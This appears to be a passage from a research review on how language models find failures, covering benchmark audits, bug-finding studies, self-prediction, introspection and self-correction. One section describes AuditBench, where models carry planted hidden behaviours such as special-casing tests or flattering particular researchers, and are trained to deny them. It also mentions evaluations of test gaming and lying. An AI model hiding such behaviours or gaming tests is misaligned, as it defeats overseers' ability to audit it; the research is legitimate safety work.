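Some of the failures a search reports are false alarms, because the question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. Precision is the share of reported failures that are real, and recall is the share of all real failures that the search finds. A search can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse.

For ProbeLLM, human reviewers judged 93.6% of the answer keys correct and 96.4% of the questions unambiguous. They also agreed with every automatic comparison of the target model's answers with the keys. But faulty questions are more common among the failures a search finds than among all the questions it tries, because a capable model will usually be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

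Suppose 64 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, in line with the reviewers' figure. Up to 22% of the failures could be false alarms if the search marks 290 answers wrong, compared with at most 8% if it marks 800 wrong. The share of failures that are real therefore tends to fall as the target model improves, unless the tests improve too. A search that builds on its successes may make this worse by writing more questions like the faulty ones. Training on these false alarms would teach the model wrong answers.

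Song and colleagues had five students check the answers to 1,000 of SEA's questions against the Wikipedia paragraphs behind them, and every answer passed. Yet when they gave GPT-4o the relevant paragraphs for 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly, it still got only 28.6% right. They conclude that GPT-4o relied on its memory instead of the text. But some of the questions may have been ambiguous, which checking the answers against the paragraphs would not necessarily reveal.

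Benchmarks that experts have written and reviewed also contain many faulty tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect the instructions, answer keys and grading code of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major defects in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. Reviewers examined 56 of the major flags, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If 73% of all the major flags were correct, about 19% of the tasks would have a major defect. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on two coding benchmarks by nearly 10%, which suggests that faulty tests caused a good deal of the apparent model failure.

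*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how such defects arise. In one scientific task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution read another. In a second, the instructions asked for drugs to be written as chemical formulas in a text notation, but the grading program looked for their ordinary names. Both defects had survived several rounds of human review, and the benchmark's creators later confirmed them.

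These audits can miss real defects and report false ones. Experts had independently corrected 24 defects in a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20, at a total cost of under $15. The models also reported many problems that weren't on the experts' list, but some of these may be real. For example, all five noticed that one reference program silently discarded two samples, an error the experts had missed. Wang and colleagues similarly tested their auditor on a benchmark whose maintainers had published corrections, and it found 14 of the 21 defects.

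Auditing is therefore a low-effort way to clean up a set of model-written tests before anyone counts the failures. It works better with several models than with one, but someone still has to review the flagged tests.

### Planting flaws to measure recall

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so researchers can measure recall only on flaws they already know about. One solution is to plant the flaws, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Another responds to impossible programming problems with code that works only for the test cases. These are undesirable habits more than wrong answers, but finding them requires the same kind of search.

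The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which gave 56 models in total. A different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the target model, sometimes with an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. AuditBench therefore measures recall but provides little information about precision, because wrong guesses were not penalised.

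With ordinary conversation alone, the searcher succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. When the searcher had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs.

The gains also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. But no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession.

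Even with good evidence, the searcher sometimes failed to produce the right explanation. For the model that cheats on programming problems, one tool highlighted internal features related to programming competitions. The searcher responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the solutions worked only on the test cases. Success with planted flaws may also not carry over to natural ones, as in the tests of slice discovery. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrowly trained behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge during ordinary training.

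### Finding real bugs in software

Real software bugs come with a known answer because maintainers record what they repair. In these studies, the model looks for failures in a program instead of a language model, but it still has to write tests for failures nobody has pointed out.

*TestExplora* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,389 tasks built from 482 software projects. The model gets faulty code and documentation describing what the code should do, but no hint about the bug. It has to write a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. According to Microsoft's project page, the tasks come from 1,552 real sets of code changes, and some of the documentation is automatically generated.

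The documentation matters because a tester that infers the correct behaviour from the code will write tests that the buggy code passes. A language model that tests itself has the same problem if it uses its usual answers as the answer key, because its confident errors will all be marked correct.

The best model on its own succeeded on 16.06% of the tasks. A software agent running GPT-5-mini, which could explore the project before writing its test, succeeded on 17.27%, or 29.7% with five attempts.

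*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and gave them even less direction. The researchers took 20 software projects as they stood in January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then looked for bugs in the old code. Models asked to inspect a whole project at once found less than 1% of the known bugs, so the researchers divided the code into 740 small portions and ran a separate search on each. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of the bugs and cost $1,185.

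In every run, at most 8.1% of the reports matched a known bug. Precision could be higher than that, because the list of known bugs contains only those that somebody fixed. A panel of models judged that 84% of the unmatched reports in a sample described real bugs. The researchers graded 180 reports themselves and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both could decide.

The models therefore found real bugs, but not a representative selection. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up about 19% of their reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle one supported kind of input made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest this is because people notice bugs by using the software, while the models mostly read the code.

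Repeating the search helps. Pooling five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 raised the share of known bugs it found from 15.9% to 26.7%. But the same model tends to return to the same places. Within a given type of bug, reports from different runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. The remaining bugs may need a different kind of search, such as running the software the way its users do.

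### Searching one's own failures or another model's

In most of these studies, the searcher and the target were different, and the ground truth came from outside both:

| System | Searcher | Target | Where the ground truth came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Capability Discovery, as tested by Song and colleagues | GPT-4o | Models including GPT-4o | Mostly the searcher's own knowledge |
| AutoBencher, in the same tests | GPT-4o | Models including GPT-4o | Wikipedia |
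| SEA | GPT-4o | Models including GPT-4o | Wikipedia |
| ProbeLLM, main experiment | GPT-5.2 | 12 other models | Web search, Python and the searcher's reasoning |
| AuditBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Behaviours the researchers had planted |
| TestExplora | Several language models | Software | Documentation and the maintainers' repairs |
| PROBE | Ten language models | Software | Bugs that maintainers later fixed |

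A model may be better or worse than other models at finding its own failures. It may not write questions about its own coverage gaps, and another model from the same family may share those gaps. A model with web access can still test itself by writing questions that it would get wrong without that access, but the information comes from outside the model.

ProbeLLM comes closest to directly comparing tests a model writes for itself with tests other models write for it. GPT-5.2 got 32% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% wrong when Llama 3.3 70B did, and its failures formed ten clusters in both cases. In another experiment, which traced how failures changed across model generations, GPT-5.2 got 29% wrong and its failures formed only five clusters. If that experiment used ProbeLLM's usual question writer, GPT-5.2 wrote its own questions.

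That would fit the idea that a model finds a narrower range of its own failures, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from about 400 questions, so a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance, and the number of clusters can also vary between runs. Llama is an older and weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its higher figure may come from writing more questions with wrong answer keys rather than from being the best searcher. Using Llama instead of Claude to write the questions raised the error rate by 14 to 25 points for the three stronger targets but by only 6 points for the weakest. Faulty keys would produce this pattern, because a weak model would have failed many of those questions anyway.

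A fair test would give each searcher the same target, tools and budget, then have people check the reported failures. It would also need some flaws known in advance, such as AuditBench's planted behaviours, to show which ones each searcher missed.

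## Can a model predict where it will fail?

The Wikipedia search by Song and colleagues used 20,000 questions per model to look for failures. It would need far fewer if a model could predict its own weak topics. But a model's predictions about itself may contain little information, or only information that applies to language models in general.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should be right about 70% of the time when it gives a confidence of 70%. A model discriminates if its confidence is higher on the tasks where it succeeds than on those where it fails. It can have either property without the other. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly:

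| | Confidence on the 60 right answers | Confidence on the 40 wrong answers | Average confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 93% | 1.0 | 0.33 |

AUROC measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than random. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

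Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Model B is badly overconfident, yet its 40 errors received its 40 lowest scores. A has the better Brier score because that measure heavily penalises B's overconfidence. For finding failures, though, discrimination matters more than calibration. A developer who knows that B is overconfident can lower all its scores, but no such adjustment would put A's scores in a useful order.

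A single score for self-knowledge can therefore mislead. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models hard exam questions and then asked whether they knew how to solve them. The score was the share of questions on which the model's yes or no matched whether it got the question right. A model that gets only 10% of the questions right could score 90% by always replying "no", even if it can't tell which ones it will get right. Across a wider set of tests, the best of 18 models, mostly from 2025, roughly equalled the human averages overall. But most models did markedly worse than the 36 human participants in metacognition and self-awareness, the two categories that include these judgements.

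### Confidence before attempting a task

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The predictions worked well on familiar kinds of question and partly carried over to new kinds, though they were less well calibrated there. The training required an answer key to establish which questions the model could answer.

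*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own success at programming tasks. In the first of three experiments, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models were not consistently better on either measure, although Claude models did improve.

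In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its successes and failures would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and this history stayed in the conversation.

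All the models remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time even after repeated failures, but some became more selective. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet 3.5 had some ability from the start to tell which tasks it could solve. That ability didn't improve, but experience of failure led it to decline the tasks it was less sure about.

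In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems that required many steps, and estimated their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination, but it also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail. GPT-4o was the only model whose overconfidence fell substantially. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their answer than after the first step, and models that reasoned before acting did no better than the rest.

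These models date from 2025 or earlier. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested more recent ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. It compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers checked the average against the results of up to 32 attempts.

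| Model | Overconfidence, easier benchmark | Overconfidence, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. None of them beat the baseline of predicting a model's average success rate for every task, which would score about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.24 to 0.25 for the small models. The estimates may still rank the tasks usefully, because Brier scores also penalise overconfidence.

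Two tasks from the harder benchmark show how uneven the estimates are. On one, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. On the other, which involved a web connection with login tokens, it predicted 88% and failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% for that task, and succeeded 26 times. The predictions may have depended mostly on how difficult the task looked, and little on the ability of the model making them.

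### How often models guess

A model can also reveal what it knows about its limits by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company, which tests models independently, reports a "hallucination rate":

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and has a rate of 59%, it answers about 177 of the other 300 wrongly.

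Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

Developers can evidently reduce guessing. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (The company has since changed the questions, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-6.2.)

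A model can have a low rate without being good at predicting where it will fail, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model with extensive knowledge can still guess. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

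Questions the model declines to answer are useful in a search for failures because they show directly where it lacks knowledge. Its wrong answers are harder to find because they carry no sign of this gap.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general?

Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will do worse on questions about law than on arithmetic. The prediction could come from self-knowledge, but if all language models do worse on law, the model could also have learned this from text about other models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed the experiments in *Strangers to Themselves* to distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge about language models.

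The study tested twelve model entries on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured accuracy by subject, and the other eight covered behaviour such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects, gaming a test, discriminating between demographic groups, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. Six of the entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each entered once with reasoning and once without.

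Each evaluation consisted of several conditions, such as the subjects of an exam. The researchers measured how often the model showed a certain behavior in each condition, then asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, which is +1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones and around 0 if there is no relationship.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation, all evaluations | Correlation, accuracy by subject |
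|---|---|---|
| The model, given only a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model, shown its own results on other conditions | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same results | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model, shown the items but asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | +0.35 | +0.62 |
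| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 | +0.83 |

The models' predictions about themselves were almost worthless when the models saw only a description. Seeing the exact items raised the correlation to +0.24, but the models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general (+0.28, a difference that could be chance). Without this control, the +0.24 might have looked like modest self-knowledge.

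The +0.35 from other models' answers comes from averaging several predictions, which cancels out some of their random errors. A single model's prediction lacks this advantage. A fairer test takes one model's answers at a time and compares them with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. When models were shown the items, their answers had an average correlation of +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. The gap should be larger if models had much private knowledge of themselves.

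Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether models differ enough for self-knowledge to be useful. For accuracy by subject, they estimated that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, because largely the same subjects are hard for every model. A developer looking for weak subjects would therefore learn more from other models' test results than from asking the model. On evaluations of whether an agent follows company policy, up to about 97% of the variation was specific to the model. Yet models shown the opening of each of those tasks predicted their behaviour poorly, with correlations of +0.11 and +0.22. This may not be purely a failure of self-knowledge, since a long interaction is hard to predict from its opening.

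The models' predictions contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not. After controlling for that behaviour, predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with the results. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or the models may have read the items in a way that the other models' behaviour did not capture.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. This fits the overconfidence Barkan and colleagues found, and it suggests that developers who want a model to predict its own failures should ask it where a typical AI model would fail.

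Frontier models were little better than smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for their direct self-reports was only 0.02 higher, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

Most of these evaluations measure conduct. Only one measures whether answers are right, and it groups questions by broad subject. Predicting that law will be harder than arithmetic is much easier than identifying a narrow type of question the model is likely to fail, such as those that need three table lookups.

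### Training a model on its own record

If models do not know their own tendencies, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, including how often they agreed with different kinds of statements. The models became better at predicting their behaviour in categories left out of the training. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from +0.46 to between +0.74 and +0.93, depending on whether actual behaviour was measured before or after the training.

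That distinction exists because the training also changed how the models behaved. Llama's behaviour changed the most, and its predictions partly described how it had behaved before training. A second round of training could update the predictions but might change the behaviour again. Repairing any blind spot would raise the same problem, since training that removes an error may also make the model's description of its weaknesses outdated.

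The changes in behaviour can also make the training look more successful than it was. On the discrimination evaluation, the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's self-report and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But its behaviour had also become more like that of other models, and so easier for anyone to predict. The average behaviour of the other models predicted Gemma's with a correlation 0.12 higher than before, which leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma.

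The improvement did not extend to predicting accuracy by subject, which matters most for finding errors. The correlation between self-reported and actual accuracy by subject fell from +0.23 to +0.20 for Gemma and from −0.13 to −0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

A different kind of training taught models to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this task rose from 46% to 74%, compared with 43% for always choosing the most common answer. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025) had earlier taken success at this task as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. But the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its general behaviour barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

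Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this, though they did not test it by looking inside the models. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the reply it is about to give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. Its error rate over thousands of law questions is not present in its activity at any one moment. Training can make the model memorise that rate, but the model cannot use it to work out its error rate for medicine.

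### Evidence of limited introspection

Some experiments find that models can report on their internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this in models from Anthropic using concept injection. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in all capitals, then subtracted its activity on a comparison text to get a pattern for "all capitals". He then added this pattern to the model's activity, told it that someone might be inserting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed any.

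Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the right place and strength. In one example, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it must have drawn on its internal activity.

In another experiment, Lindsey placed an out-of-place word, "bread", in the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was apparently checking some record of its earlier activity to decide whether it had meant to write the word.

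Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable, with failure still the norm. Noticing an injected concept is also very different from noticing a false belief, because the injected concept is out of place, while a confident error may produce the same internal activity as a correct answer. The experiment is therefore compatible with the negative results from Blandfort and Pawar, who asked about tendencies over many situations. It does not show whether a model could learn to detect internal signs of uncertainty that it does not currently report.

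### Ranking errors without self-knowledge

A model can usefully predict its failures without privileged self-knowledge. If it recognises that a question is long, obscure or ambiguous, it can lower its confidence for the same reasons an outside observer would. For finding failures, all that matters is how well the model's confidence ranks questions by how likely it is to get them wrong.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. It expresses low confidence in 300 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and high confidence in the other 700, of which 100 are wrong. Its AUROC is only 0.625, but a reviewer who checks the 300 low-confidence answers will find 100 errors, compared with about 60 in a random sample of the same size. Some systems that train models to write questions similarly use uncertainty to select questions worth practising.

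The other 100 errors are "unknown unknowns", and they make up one in seven of the high-confidence answers. Better calibration would not necessarily make them easier to find. The model could match its success rate by lowering its confidence on all 700 answers to about 86%, but that would not separate the errors from the correct answers.

A developer who can check even a sample of the answers can look for groups of tasks where the model's success rate falls furthest below its confidence. On the login-token task, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence of 88% gave no sign of the failure, which was detected only because the benchmark included a program to check each attempt.

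## Can a model recognise and correct its own wrong answers?

A model that can't predict its failures might still notice them afterwards by rereading its answers. Early research on this gave mixed results. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, including their own. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and larger models could use their own critiques to write better summaries. But even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they didn't express in their critiques.

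In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. The models rarely fixed their errors and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Some earlier experiments had used an answer key to decide when to stop revising, which prevented models from changing answers that were already right.

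Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) then tested separately whether models could find a mistake and whether they could fix it. Models were poor at locating the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, but could often correct it once someone pointed it out. Of the four steps of a repair, recognising the failure was harder for them than obtaining the right answer.

The results above come from models that are now several generations old. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) got much better self-correction from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, which were then among the best models. They used carefully written prompts and no extra training. The model wrote a proof, tried to improve it, and then checked it step by step under instructions to act as a strict examiner. It used the list of errors and gaps to revise the proof, and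 repeated the cycle. The procedure accepted a proof only if it passed five checks.

With each of the three models, this procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models picked the best of 32 attempts instead, they scored between 21% and 38%. Huang and Yang observed that the checks seldom missed a serious error, but didn't measure the miss rate. Self-correction without an answer key can therefore work, at least for strong models on mathematical proofs.

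### The same error in two places

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench helps explain why models miss errors they can correct. It places the same wrong answer in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is "The answer is 3." If a model corrects the error only when it is in the user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it missed the error in its own reply.

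Tsui measures the difference like this:

gap = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 90% of the time when the error is the user's and 30% of the time when the error is its own, the gap is 1 − 30/90, or 67%. The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 models without a built-in reasoning stage. For two commercial models, it was 52.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4% (Claude Sonnet 4).

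The benchmark has three sets of problems. One consists of trivial questions, another of school mathematics with a planted reasoning error, and the third of harder mathematics with errors that language models had made. Tsui also tried adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply:

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
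| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. Because the benchmark contains only wrong answers, these figures don't count any right answers that a model might abandon after the same prompt. Someone who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to add "Wait" to all of them, including the right ones.

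Tsui traces the problem to the examples used for fine-tuning. People tend to write and prefer polished answers, which don't show a mistake being made and then corrected. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those reasoning datasets. The gap fell by 76%. On school mathematics, the model recovered from 36% of the errors in its own reply, up from 2%. Its accuracy after errors in the user's message fell from 65% to 56%, which accounts for a small part of the narrower gap. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, which suggests that the model had learned a habit of rechecking. Any such habit came from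 other models, which had written the examples.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. He measured how a model's internal activity differed, on average, when an error appeared in its own reply rather than in the user's message. He then subtracted this pattern of differences while the model processed its own error. On school mathematics, this raised Llama's correction rate from 2% to as much as 31%, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the model's activity along the first pattern, so adding the word must work mainly in some other way.

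Reasoning models correct their own errors about as often as the user's, and some correct their own slightly more often. Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of errors in its own reply with reasoning switched off and 84% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate from 12% to 87%. This failure to use knowledge the model already has is therefore probably much less common in current models that reason before they answer.

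### Errors that models really made

Models did far worse on errors they had made themselves. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

A planted error such as "1 + 1 = 3" is one the model would almost never make itself. The model has the knowledge to correct it, so if it doesn't, it has failed to use that knowledge. Natural errors are biased in the opposite direction, because they come from questions where the model's knowledge or reasoning has already failed. For example, a model that accepts a false theorem in its own answer will probably accept it again when the user states it.

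The same model can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65% of planted errors in school mathematics when they appeared in the user's message, but only 9.9% of its own errors on a mixed set of mathematics problems. The mixed set included much harder questions, but the figure rose to just 12.4% without its two hardest sources, so difficulty explains only a little of the difference.

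These figures are lower limits on unused knowledge, since a model may have agreed with a mistaken user even when it could have given the right answer. The remaining errors are not all confident ones either. Some may have come from a chance choice of words, and the model would have answered correctly on a second attempt. Distinguishing these from confident errors would require sampling each question many times. All three models tested were small, and larger ones might do better.

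### The generation–verification gap

If a model sometimes gets a question right, it can improve by recognising its better answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain in this way. (This is not the team that searched Wikipedia for factual errors.) They define the generation–verification gap as

gap = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average score of model f's answers, which is its accuracy when each answer is either right or wrong. û is the score the model gives each of its own answers, and w turns this score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers that pass a threshold and 0 for the rest, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

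A model might answer a question 100 times and get 40 right. If it accepts 32 of the 40 right answers and 24 of the 60 wrong ones, 32 of the 56 accepted answers are right. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 40% to 57%, a gap of 17 percentage points. If the model instead accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, accuracy stays at 40% and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for a confident error, however good the model's judgement, because every sample is the same wrong answer and there is no right one to select.

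Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The models judged these answers in several ways, such as labelling them correct or incorrect, scoring them from 1 to 10, or comparing them in pairs. The models were generous judges, and their most common score was 10. These are the gains, in percentage points, for three sizes of Qwen2:

| Task | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
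|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, three checks combined | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

The gains in mathematics shrink as models get larger, partly because they have fewer errors left to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gain on each question by the room for improvement. With suitable checking methods, this relative gain grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining.

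Checking a finished Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but the smaller models couldn't do even that reliably. The largest Qwen2 model solved only 8.8% of puzzles, but it recognised its correct solutions well enough to nearly triple that figure.

On trivia questions the gap was below one point at every model size, even though the largest model answered only 41% of them correctly. A model needs the same fact to judge an answer as to produce it, so asking a model that lacks the fact to check its answer adds little.

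### Recognising facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them, but this difference usually disappeared with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to recognise them.

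A commercial model, GPT-5.4, showed a similar pattern. It gave the right score for about 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When someone proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it judged a right score and a wrong score independently, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time.

Davidson and colleagues usually supplied the wrong answer, while Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had written. A model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia may correctly reject Perth, but it will probably accept Sydney. A model's ability to reject a wrong answer it was given is therefore only weak evidence that it can reject its own.

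Davidson and colleagues also found that some wrong answers are harder for models to reject than others. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain position on the American music charts in a given week. The models rejected a random top-ten song more often than a song that had held that position a week earlier or later.

In another experiment, they taught models a fact, then replaced the answer in all the training sentences and continued training. The models began to give the new answer, but when asked to check the old answer they still accepted it. If the same thing happened after a repair, a model that used its own judgement to filter later training data could accept examples containing the old mistake. None of the training sentences had said that the old answer was wrong, so adding examples that explicitly reject it might help.

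### Why the gains level off

A developer can turn a gap into a lasting improvement by fine-tuning the model on the answers that the model itself accepted. When Song and colleagues did this repeatedly on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The models' answers had also become less varied. The models were more likely to answer correctly in a single attempt, but less likely to find at least one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare right answers and so settled on wrong ones. They also warn that part of an apparent gain can come from formatting. Two of the models improved by more than the gap could explain, because fine-tuning had taught them to present answers in the form the test required.

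Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off mathematically. Their model has two quantities. U_s is the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects as the best of several. Uncertainty here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, so it is low for answers the model considers likely. The difference between the two, G = U_s − U_v, drives the improvement:

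dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants estimated from the results. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones and the difference between them shrinks:

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α − β)t)

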